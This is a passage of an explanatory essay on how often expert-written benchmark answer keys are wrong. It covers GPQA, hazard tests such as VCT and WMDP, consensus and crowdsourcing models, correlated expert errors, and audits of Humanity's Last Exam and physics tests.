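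None of this shows that the key is correct, and a wrong key helps a question to pass. In the version of the bread question whose key wrongly says that the bagged loaf dried out, the three non-experts search the web, find good articles about starch and choose the right answer. All three are marked wrong, so the question appears to be one that people can't answer by searching the web.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 10 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys, and that non-experts pick the true answer half the time and otherwise pick one of the other options at random. The team keeps a question if at least two of three non-experts pick an answer other than the key.

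- Of the 90 sound questions, half survive, which leaves 45.
- On the 10 with wrong keys, each non-expert matches the key only one time in six, so about 93% survive, which leaves roughly 9.

The share of wrong keys has risen from 10% to about 17%, although nobody has made a new mistake. Checking the keys against expert answers should lower that share, because experts should match a wrong key less often than a right one. The search test is therefore safe only alongside a serious expert check, which offers less protection as the questions get harder for experts.

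The non-experts' opinions are not much help in finding bad keys. The *GPQA* summary reports that they were "extremely overconfident" at most levels of stated confidence, so an outsider who is sure that the key is wrong is usually mistaken. The sources they find could still be useful. If all three choose the same option and two of them link to the same review article, an expert should read that article before anyone labels the question difficult.

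### How the hazard tests compare

Experts reviewed all three hazard tests below to some extent, but none of the papers describes two experts answering every question blind.

| Test | Collected and kept | Expert review | Blind expert answers | Non-expert search test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (ordinary science) | 546 questions, 448 kept | Two experts comment, author revises once | Two per question | Three people per question |
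| VCT (hazard) | Over 500 questions, 322 kept | Double-blind review and editing | 36 virologists, for the baseline | Yes |
| WMDP (hazard) | 3,668 questions kept | At least two experts from different organisations | None described | None described |
| TroubleshootingBench (hazard) | Over 100 protocols, 52 kept | Check between experts, then selection by hand | 12 scientists, for the baseline | None described |

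VCT is the closest to GPQA. SecureBio recruited many of its virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six years. The 68 contributors submitted over 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed and edited each one. After the non-expert test, 322 questions remained, 221 with an image and 101 without.

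The term "double-blind" can mislead here, because a reviewer who does not know the author's name may still see the author's answer. In academic publishing, the term means that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. This protects a junior virologist who wants to contradict a famous one, which matters in a small field where everybody meets at the same conference. SecureBio does not say in its announcement whether reviewers committed to an answer before seeing the recorded one. A reviewer who rewrites a statement also becomes one of its authors and can no longer check it independently.

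Blind answers to VCT exist because SecureBio needed them for its expert baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 virologists took part. Reviewers could use their answers to look for doubtful keys, much as the GPQA team used its 191 misses. Because the virologists scored so low, though, there would be many misses to read, and most would probably differ from the key on one or two statements within an item.

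The announcement also gives no pass mark for the non-experts, which matters a good deal for a multiple-response test. If searching lets an outsider judge each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, that person will get about a third of whole items right. If three such people try each item, and it is dropped only when at least two of them get it right, about 75% of items will survive, even though the web supplied most of the answer. Marking each statement separately would make the search test much stricter.

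WMDP relied on review alone. Li and colleagues had at least two experts from different organisations check the quality of every question, a sensible precaution because people who share a laboratory tend to share habits and mistakes. They also "cross-checked" the biology and chemistry questions, but only for sensitive content, so an expert could correctly judge a question harmless without noticing that its answer key was wrong.

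Lighter checking may have been reasonable for WMDP, because its answers are easier to document. The team drew on published biology papers to write the questions, and it says that some of the areas covered consist mainly of knowledge available from routine online sources. A reviewer can check an answer based on a paper against that paper. The budget would also have left little room for more checking. WMDP cost a little over $200,000, or about $55 a question, while a GPQA question that worked perfectly cost at least $195 in fees, with $125 for the author, $40 for the two experts and $30 for the three non-experts.

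TroubleshootingBench relied largely on the contributors' own experience. Wallace and colleagues report that scientists submitted over 100 protocols with three questions each. After experts cross-checked the submissions for quality, OpenAI selected 52 protocols by hand, which gives 156 questions. If a scientist had adapted a protocol from a publication, several steps had to be substantially different. This rule about where the material comes from replaces the search test. It takes less work, but it doesn't show that an outsider would fail, because a general article on the technique might explain the planted error.

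Twelve other scientists then answered one question from each protocol, 52 in total, to set the baseline. They did not blind-answer the remaining 104 questions, two thirds of the total. Even for those 52, OpenAI describes the answers as a threshold for models, and computing a threshold doesn't require asking why an expert disagreed with the key.

Independent answers would be especially useful for short-answer questions. If an expert proposes a cause for a failed experiment that the author never considered, either the expert has misunderstood the protocol or the key is incomplete. An expert who already knows the planted error is much less likely to think of the alternative.

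The work also stays useful for only a short time. OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in August 2025, and by September 2026 it was considering retiring the test because models might be close to the highest score it can usefully measure. OpenAI said the same of its private tacit-knowledge set. The experts' most common answer differs from the key on only 12 of that set's 60 questions, and the GPQA team read through almost 16 times as many disagreements. One specialist with access could review every expert's reasons on those 12 questions in a day or two, and would learn more about the key than from another round of model scores.

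## How much the agreement of a few experts proves

When a validator answers an item blind and matches the author's key, two people have separately reached the same answer. How strongly this supports the key depends on how often each of them is right. If the key records only a consensus, there are no known answers to score them against. Anthropologists have the same problem when they question people about an unfamiliar culture. They know neither the correct answers nor which informants are reliable, but under certain assumptions they can work out both from the pattern of agreement.

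### Inferring the key from the answers alone

*Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) sets out the mathematics for yes-or-no questions. It builds on the cultural consensus model, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed for anthropology in *Culture as Consensus*. In this model, people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who are guessing. For example, tennis players will mostly give the same answers about the rules of tennis, while the answers of people who have never played will vary.

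The model makes three assumptions:

- Each item has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone.
- Respondents agree only because each of them tends towards the correct answer. Apart from that, their answers are independent.
- A respondent is equally likely to know the answer to any item, so all the items are equally hard.

A respondent knows the answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the L options. On four-option items, someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 85% of the time, because a quarter of the guesses succeed. Two respondents, i and j, give the same answer with probability

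M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

The tester can measure M by counting matches, and then rearrange the formula to find the product of the two competences:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose three microbiologists, Ana, Ben and Chloe, take a long four-option test. Ana and Ben match on 61% of items, Ana and Chloe on 55%, and Ben and Chloe on 47.5%. The products of their competences are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30 respectively. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, which is the square of Ana's competence. The tester can therefore work out, without an answer key, that Ana's competence is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Chloe's is 0.5.

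The tester can now infer the key by giving more weight to the more competent respondents. For yes-or-no items, the weight is ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), the logarithm of the odds that the respondent is right. The weight is 2.9 for a competence of 0.9 and 1.1 for a competence of 0.5, so one respondent at 0.9 outvotes two at 0.5. In simulations that Batchelder and Romney describe, this rule beat a simple majority whenever the respondents differed in competence.

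Weighting gives more influence to respondents who agree with others, so an expert who is often right when everyone else is wrong will look incompetent and get less weight. It therefore won't correct the answer key when one microbiologist rightly blames antibiotic in the milk and four colleagues blame the starter culture.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. The estimates of competence correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the inferred key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. With only four students, two strong and two weak, the key was still right on 37. The full group's key was wrong on the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most of the students thought this was true, but the star was Kirk Douglas. The method's probabilities were all so close to 0 or 1 that they were no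 use for spotting the error.

A second trial in the same paper shows even more clearly that the method measures what a group believes. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. They agreed so well that the model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. But 17 of the 24 had said that polio was not contagious, so the model presumably classified it that way, although polio is contagious. This was not a failure for Romney and colleagues, who wanted to know what the townspeople believed, but it would be a serious one for a tester who wants to know how a virus behaves.

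The method can detect a lack of consensus. When the interviewers asked which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, assigning each person a single level of competence could not explain who agreed with whom, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no shared set of beliefs about this. But when people do agree, this check can't show whether their shared answer is correct.

### How many experts it takes

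If just Ana and Ben had taken the test, the tester would know only that their competences multiply to 0.48. They could be 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.96 and 0.5. With one equation and two unknowns, the tester couldn't tell which, and a longer test would only measure the product more precisely.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give an example with yes-or-no labels. Two raters both say yes on 31% of items, both say no on 31%, and disagree in each direction on 19%. Raters who are right 80% and 70% of the time would produce these figures, but so would raters who are right 98% and 62.5% of the time. Two raters can be enough to determine each one's accuracy if the items fall into two groups with different proportions of items whose correct answer is yes, provided each rater is as error-prone in one group as in the other. A tester could arrange this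 with true-false statements, but would then have no spare data for checking the assumptions.

Three experts form three pairs, whose match rates are just enough to estimate each expert's competence. This leaves no extra data to test the model, so the match rates will usually fit it even when its assumptions are false. Four experts form six pairs, and only four competence levels need estimating, so a bad fit may show up.

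Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed a similar problem in medicine, where several observers record a patient's condition and nobody knows the true state. Their procedure can start from the majority answers, estimate each observer's error rates by comparison with those answers, use the rates to improve the answers, and repeat until nothing changes. It estimates a separate rate for each kind of error. This would suit multiple-response items, since one virologist may accept too many false statements while another rejects too many true ones. It would be less useful for single-choice items, where an answer letter has no consistent meaning across items.

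The key assumption is again that the observers' answers are independent given the true answer, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, says they need three observers who label enough of the same items. If the assumptions hold, the error rate of the inferred answers falls exponentially as the number of observers grows.

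Estimating the experts' competence takes fewer people than producing a reliable key. Batchelder and Romney calculated how many equally competent respondents it takes to settle at least 95% of a set of true-false items at a chosen confidence level. Their competence figures can be converted to the share of items each respondent gets right.

| Share each respondent gets right | Needed for 95% confidence | Needed for 99% confidence |
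|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17 | 23 |
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 85% | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 6 | 7 |
| 95% | 4 | 4 |

These are minimums, because the calculation assumes that the experts' competence is known. If the virologists who took VCT judged each statement correctly about 74% of the time, one possibility consistent with their scores, settling most statements with 99% confidence would take roughly two dozen of them. The few virologists behind each recorded answer may have known their items much better than the test-takers did, and they could check and edit the items, which the model doesn't allow for. But if they were only as accurate as the test-takers, their votes alone would not be enough to reach that confidence.

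### What a match between two experts is worth

Most items have at best two or three expert answers, one of them the author's. Suppose two experts each answer a four-option item correctly with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. They are both right with probability p². They are both wrong with probability (1 − p)², but choose the same wrong option in only a third of those cases. So the share of their agreed answers that is right is

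p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/3)

If each expert is right 80% of the time, the probability that an answer they agree on is correct is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.013), or 98%. Two such experts can therefore produce a very good key, as long as the tester drops the 35% of items on which they disagree.

The result depends heavily on which wrong options the experts choose. If every mistake is the same tempting option, two experts who are both wrong always agree, so the formula no longer divides by three.

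| Each expert is right | Agreed answers right, mistakes spread evenly | Agreed answers right, mistakes all on one option |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 94% |
| 65% | 91% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

The figure in the middle row is roughly the rate at which the second experts on GPQA, the ordinary science test, matched its key. At 50% with one tempting wrong option, an answer the experts agree on is as likely to be wrong as right.

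Real items probably lie between the two columns, perhaps nearer the less favourable one, because good question writers try to make wrong options tempting. Most of the recent measurements of shared errors come from AI models, which may not err as people do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than the one time in three expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to almost every question.

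### Mistakes that experts share

Both columns of the table apply only when one expert's mistake on an item does not make the other's more likely. But experts who learned the same false rule from the same textbook will give the same wrong answer, even if the tester carefully keeps them apart.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option items on baking, every food chemist has learned the same mistake on 50 items, such as the belief that a loaf in a sealed bag goes stale by drying out. On the other 950, each chemist is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Two chemists will agree on about 671 items. Of these agreed answers, 608 are right, 13 are wrong by coincidence and 50 are wrong because of the shared mistakes. About 9% of the agreed answers are wrong, compared with 2% if there were no shared mistakes.

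Keeping only the items on which five chemists all agree almost eliminates coincidental errors, but it raises the share of wrong answers to about 14%. All five independently get an item right only about 33% of the time, so just 311 of the correct answers remain, along with all 50 shared mistakes.

Keeping every item on which at least three of the five agree would bring it down to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree makes the key worse, because it discards hundreds of sound items over one person's slip and keeps the items on which all five make the same mistake. Unanimity can still help find answers free of individual slips, but a test built only from unanimous items will contain a higher proportion of the field's common errors.

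Shared mistakes also inflate estimates of the experts' accuracy. Each chemist is right on 76% of the 1,000 items (80% of 950). From their match rate of 67%, the consensus model would estimate 81%, because it attributes all agreement beyond chance to knowledge. Adding more chemists with the same false beliefs would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Experts who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers found a similar problem when they tried to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Similar errors often appeared in the different versions, according to *Probably not*, a University of Washington teaching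 slide about their experiments, which adds that extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. So if two experts each have a 20% error rate, a tester can't multiply the rates and conclude that both will be wrong only 4% of the time.

Experts can also agree because they share a convention, even if they share no false belief. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models calculated the energy released by a reaction and all answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. The study counts this as a shared error by the models, but a chemist might well call it a fault in the item if the question did not ask for an answer per gram. Either way, the tester could not have learned from the models' agreement which units the question's author intended.

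### Why more reviewers of one background add little

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources whose errors go together is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for J experts:

equivalent independent experts = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

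Here ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the experts always err together. With a correlation of 0.2, five experts are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. Adding more experts can never raise this number above five (1 divided by 0.2). The formula is strictly for averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes on multiple-choice items.

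Broomell and Budescu report correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgements in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If doctors' errors were as closely correlated as their judgements, even a large panel would be worth little more than one doctor. But good doctors agree partly because they are right, so their errors could be much less correlated. Measuring that correlation would require comparing their judgements with the true answers.

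A test owner short of experts might use AI models as extra validators. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges decide which of two responses was better, then checked their decisions against trusted answers. The judges were five models, each prompted in two ways. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Adding a model from a second or third company may therefore provide much less evidence than it seems to.

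Choosing different kinds of reviewers helped more. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a group of six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3%, so independence cannot fully make up for lower accuracy.

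Hogarth's earlier work on groups of human experts, which Broomell and Budescu summarise, supports the same strategy. Adding an expert who lowers the average correlation can improve a group's judgment more than adding one who is individually more accurate. Broomell and Budescu's model, which treats an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence plus noise, can help identify where to look for such a person. In the model, experts agree more when they weigh the evidence similarly, but the correlation between the pieces of evidence matters most. If all the evidence points the same way, even people who reason differently will reach the same conclusion.

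A second microbiologist from the question writer's old laboratory would be a poor validator for a question about yogurt that won't set. A technician who has dealt with failures at fifty dairies might know less theory but has seen different evidence. People who write hazard tests have less choice, since many of the few suitable experts share training or employers.

### Kappa, alpha and accuracy

Test papers often summarise expert agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters:

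κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the two experts would agree if each chose each answer as often as before but without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the others, as is usual when experts review keys. Say two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 keys. They both approve 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84%. But if each had picked 10 keys to reject at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, so the reviewers hardly agree about which keys are bad.

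Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and comes to 0.12 for the same two reviewers. It can handle more than two raters, missing answers and graded scales, which makes it more convenient for hazard tests in which each expert answers only the items in their own field.

Neither statistic uses the correct answers, so neither can measure accuracy. Without shared mistakes, the two food chemists agree on 65% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.54 if their choices are spread evenly over the four options. This is only moderate agreement by common rules of thumb, yet 98% of their agreed answers are right. With the shared mistakes, kappa rises slightly to 0.56 but only 91% of the agreed answers are right, so a test owner who chose the key with the higher kappa would choose the less accurate one.

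A low kappa is a useful warning that the wording may be ambiguous, the reviewers careless or the question outside the experts' competence. A tester should investigate the cause before trusting a vote. A high kappa rules out most of these problems, but the experts may all have learned the same mistake.

To measure shared mistakes, the tester needs some items whose answers don't depend on the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges make together. In a hazard test, this set could be harmless items whose answers a document or an experiment has settled, mixed in with the rest. If experts shared a mistake on 5% of such items, a set of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one shared mistake, and a set of 20 about a 64% chance. Finding none would still not rule out shared mistakes on the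 other items, because experts may be less likely to share a mistake when the right answer has been published than when the knowledge has only passed from one colleague to another.

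## How often published keys are wrong, and why hard tests are worst

Agreement between experts can suggest that a key is sound, but someone has to recheck the items to find out how many answers are wrong. Researchers have done this for several ordinary science tests. The most carefully checked set seems to have doubtful answers on about 4% of its questions. Estimates for the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) run from 18% to 29%, and more than half of the questions in one physics test had a fault of some kind. Hard tests generally have more faulty questions than easy ones, partly because a common way of making a test hard also brings in many bad questions.

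### What counts as a wrong key

The key error rate is the share of items whose recorded answer is wrong or cannot be defended as the only right one:

key error rate = items with a wrong or indefensible answer / items checked

Two honest auditors can report very different error rates for the same test, because each has to decide who judges the answers, what evidence counts and which items to check.

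An answer key might give "Jupiter" for the question "Which planet has the most known moons?" This was correct for a few months in early 2023, until astronomers announced dozens of new moons of Saturn. One auditor might call the key wrong, while another might call it outdated or blame the question for not giving a date. The item adds to the error rate only if the auditor counts the chosen label as an error.

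*From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of the published keys for medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, saw each question with its options and key, chose its own answer and then rated the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. On 445 questions that had divided the leading models, 60 objections stood.

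| Fault | Questions | Error rate if this fault and those above it count |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer wrong | 4 | 0.9% |
| Recorded answer outdated | 2 | 1.3% |
| Another option equally defensible | 15 | 4.7% |
| Question ambiguous or flawed | 39 | 13.5% |

The error rate is below 1% on the narrowest definition and above 13% on the broadest. The broad definition is more useful for interpreting a model's score, because a model that chooses an equally good option loses the mark just as it would if the key were wrong. The narrow definition is fairer to the question's writer, who may have known the subject well but worded the question carelessly.

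Which questions are checked matters at least as much. A random sample gives an estimate of the share of bad keys in the whole test. Checking only the questions that strong models miss finds more bad keys per hour of expert time, but the share among those questions will be much higher than in the whole test.

### The five-minute rule in HLE

HLE accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed to answer. Expert reviewers then looked at the submissions, but Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify a question's full rationale if this would take more than five minutes. By comparison, the non-experts who tried to look up answers to GPQA questions spent 37 minutes on each. Some limit on checking was probably unavoidable in a test that ended up with 2,500 questions from nearly every academic field. But this one exempts the questions with the longest and most specialised reasoning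 from full verification, and mistakes in those questions are both most likely and hardest for reviewers to notice.

In 2025, FutureHouse tried its AI tools for searching the scientific literature on HLE's chemistry and biology questions and began to doubt the answer key. Its audit combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects. The margin covers sampling error, but not mistakes by the people and software that judged the answers.

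One question FutureHouse criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only five atoms of it, calculations suggest that it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it is noble. Published accounts of the Earth's noble gases omit it. These problems help explain why models failed the question, though its author might still defend the answer.

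Published literature is a good standard for questions about documented facts. It works less well for the practical knowledge that hazard tests cover, because a wrong answer that nobody has written about would pass, and a correct answer that contradicts an old paper might fail.

HLE's organisers responded with their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of them. Their figure for the whole public set is 15.4%. When they flagged a question if even one expert objected, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method, the 18% rose to 25%.

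To see why the rule makes such a difference, suppose 20% of the keys are wrong. Each reviewer notices 90% of the wrong keys but also mistakenly objects to 9% of the correct ones.

- With one reviewer per question, the audit flags 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.09, or about 25% of questions.
- If two reviewers must both object, and they judge independently, it flags 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.09², or about 17%.

Both figures miss the true 20%. A lone reviewer flags too many questions because correct keys greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rate of mistaken objections adds up. Requiring two objections almost eliminates these false alarms but lets more wrong keys through. Most of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18% could come from whether one or two objections were required, though the two audits also differed in their questions and evidence. Both groups had a stake in the result,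 since FutureHouse had tested its own products on these questions and HLE's organisers were defending their test.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the set, but some of their recorded answers may be right. A question could fail because of its rationale or notation even if its answer was right, and an uncertain question might be sound but need a specialist or reference the team did not have.

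Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, the team judged 38.2% of the recorded answers invalid. If these subjects passed at the same rate as HLE overall, about 28% of all biology and medicine answers would be invalid (0.733 × 0.382), which is very close to FutureHouse's figure. The two groups examined slightly different sets of questions, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes the organisers' 18% look somewhat low.

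Models scored roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed. This suggests that many of the corrections were right, but the models' role in making them weakens this evidence. The team had AI models attempt each question eight times and looked for extreme disagreement between their answers and the key. Models also suggested repairs, although experts made the final decisions. Corrections made with models' help will tend to raise models' scores, whether or not they make the key more accurate.

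### The physics audit

Zhai and colleagues had particular trouble with physics. Of the physics questions that did not pass, they judged only 30% to be soundly worded and left most of the others as uncertain. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a group led from Yale University, had more reviewers with the right expertise. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they had faculty members and graduate researchers check six physics tests.

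For HLE, the physicists took the 202 physics questions that need no image and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each. The model missed 98 on every attempt, and the physicists reviewed only those. They attributed 86 of the misses to the question or its recorded answer, four to the grading software and eight to the model.

In one of the 86 problems, an observer sees four stars with equal angles between every pair, and the solver has to find a ratio based on two of the angles that another observer sees between the stars. The numerator and denominator both have the form 1 − cos θ, which is never negative, yet the recorded answer is −√2. The author had the right algebraic expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step, which should have given 2 − √2. A physicist could have rejected the answer within a minute, without solving the problem.

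Most cases were less clear. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, always about whether the question was at fault. A third reviewer settled those disagreements. Excluding all 24 would still leave at least 62 faulty questions, or 31% of the 202. The reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding, which may have made them more sympathetic to the model.

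Three of the six tests, PHYBench, UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three.

| Test | Questions considered | Questions reviewed | Faulty | Share of questions considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | at least 13% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | at least 18% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | at least 26% |
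| HLE physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | at least 43% |
| CritPt | 56 | 56 | 21 | 38% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The first four figures are minimums because nobody reviewed the questions that the model got "right". CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives some idea of how many faults such a partial review could miss. Physicists reviewed all 50 of its questions and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6 Sol had matched the original key on 61% of questions, or 30.5 on average over four attempts, so at least ten of those matches must have been on faulty questions. If the physicists had reviewed only the questions the model missed, they would have overlooked at least a third of the faulty questions.

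A question can be faulty even if its key isn't wrong. One CritPt question asks for the energy of a lattice of spins without giving the formula. Physicists use two conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A good physicist who uses a different convention from the question's author will therefore not match the key. Under the definition used here, such a question counts towards the key error rate, because nobody can defend its answer as the only right one.

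CritPt's official answers are private, so the reviewers had to solve the problems themselves. The 21 faults are all in the questions, and any mistakes in the official key would be additional. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic also had experts check the test for its own use and obtained corrections to 31 problem statements. Two groups working separately both found many faults, which makes it less likely that the Yale reviewers were too strict.

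The reviews of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark were in one respect more independent than HLE's, because reviewers chose problems in their own specialty and had to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. But each problem had only one reviewer, so there is no record of how often a second specialist would have disagreed.

### Why selecting for difficulty collects errors

FutureHouse blamed HLE's errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. A correct answer from a model disqualifies a question whose key is correct, but if the key is wrong, that answer is marked as a failure and helps the question get in.

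Suppose authors draft 1,000 questions and 5% of the keys are wrong. Models miss 20% of the questions with correct keys. They "miss" 95% of the questions with wrong keys, usually by giving the true answer. The organisers keep only the questions that the models miss.

- Of the 50 questions with wrong keys, 47.5 survive on average.
- Of the 950 sound questions, 190 survive.

The surviving set has 237.5 questions, and 47.5 / 237.5 is 20%. The filter has quadrupled the error rate. In general, if e is the share of draft keys that are wrong, and models miss a share m of the questions with wrong keys and a share s of the sound ones, the error rate after filtering is

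e × m / (e × m + (1 − e) × s)

The share of wrong keys in the filtered set rises as models improve. Once models miss only 5% of the sound drafts, the filter keeps 47.5 sound questions and 47.5 with wrong keys, so half of the test's keys are wrong. Authors can write harder questions so that models again miss 20% of the sound ones, but authors probably make more mistakes on harder material. If 10% of the harder drafts have wrong keys, about 35% of the questions in the filtered set will have wrong keys.

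Wrong keys pass the non-expert search test for the same reason, but models are a harsher filter than people with a search engine because they draw on much more knowledge. A good expert review afterwards can bring the error rate partway back down. If reviewers remove half of the wrong keys in the first example and none of the sound ones, the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. They would have to remove about 79% of the wrong keys to return to the original 5%, and a reviewer with five minutes is unlikely to do that.

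The filter does remove some questions whose author made a common mistake, because the models may well make it too, match the wrong key and cause the organisers to drop the question as too easy. Filtering by model failure therefore tends to leave in mistakes particular to the author, whereas keeping only questions on which experts agree tends to leave in mistakes the experts share.

The medical audit gives an idea of how strong the effect can be with real questions. None of the twelve models matched the key on 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. Objections to the key stood on 59 of the 94, or 63%, compared with 13.5% of the questions that divided the leading models. The auditor, who did not know which group each question came from, also checked 60 random questions on which every model had matched the key. The published totals imply that objections stood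 on at most six of these.

But the 63% figure comes from an AI auditor, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In 45 of the 59 cases, the auditor's answer matched the one the other models had preferred. If they had all learned the same false rule about a drug, the auditor would have marked the key as wrong. *From Small to Large* makes the disputed questions available to doctors, who can better judge how many of the objections are right.

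Hard tests also contain many errors in fields where a proof or a computer can settle the answer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. After an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI found errors requiring correction or removal in about 42% of the original problems, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. For programming, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test, are broken. A mathematician can in principle check every FrontierMath answer conclusively, but checking is slow, and the original errors survived because nobody had done enough of it.

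### A hard test with a better key

The available evidence suggests that only about 4% of the keys in GPQA's diamond set are wrong or doubtful. This is surprising because GPQA was also designed to be difficult, and the diamond set includes only questions that most non-experts got wrong, so it should have collected errors in the same way.

The best of this evidence comes from *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which turned the question writers' explanations into step-by-step solutions. Expert validators, 17 of the 20 with a PhD in a relevant field, accepted, revised or rewrote each solution so that every step was correct. The project marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators seriously disagreed with the question's writer. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had already expressed doubt.

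These validators started from the author's explanation, so a blind check might have found more errors. Still, correcting a solution step by step takes more attention than judging whether it sounds right.

Models' scores suggest a similar figure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. If that model never matched a wrong key, no more than 3.7% of the keys could be wrong. But GPQA has been public since 2023, and a model that has seen the recorded answers could reproduce the wrong ones too.

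*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* searched many tests for questions that weak models answer almost at random while strong models converge on an option other than the key. Six of the 165 diamond questions in the analysis (3.6%) fit this pattern. A bad key would produce it, but so would a wrong option good enough to fool strong models, and the study had no experts who could tell which it was.

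These three figures may not be independent confirmation of one another, because they may not refer to the same questions and two of them come from models, which could share a misconception or have memorised an answer. They do make an error rate anywhere near 26% unlikely, which is the share of GPQA questions on which expert disagreement remained after the adjustment for slips.

Experts can also accept a faulty question. One GPQA physics question uses a technical term for the wrong kind of object and gives an incorrect coefficient. The first expert admitted a careless mistake, accepted the recorded answer and said that a solver could have found it by ruling out the options that broke certain mathematical conditions. The second expert pointed out the wrong term, but only after the single round of revision.

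The contrast between HLE and GPQA suggests that difficulty leads to the most wrong keys when keys are weakly checked. GPQA's writers had to satisfy two specialists who answered without seeing the key, while HLE's reviewers could leave a long rationale unverified. Subject and format may also explain some of the gap, since GPQA covers only three sciences and has no short-answer questions.

### An easy test with a worse key

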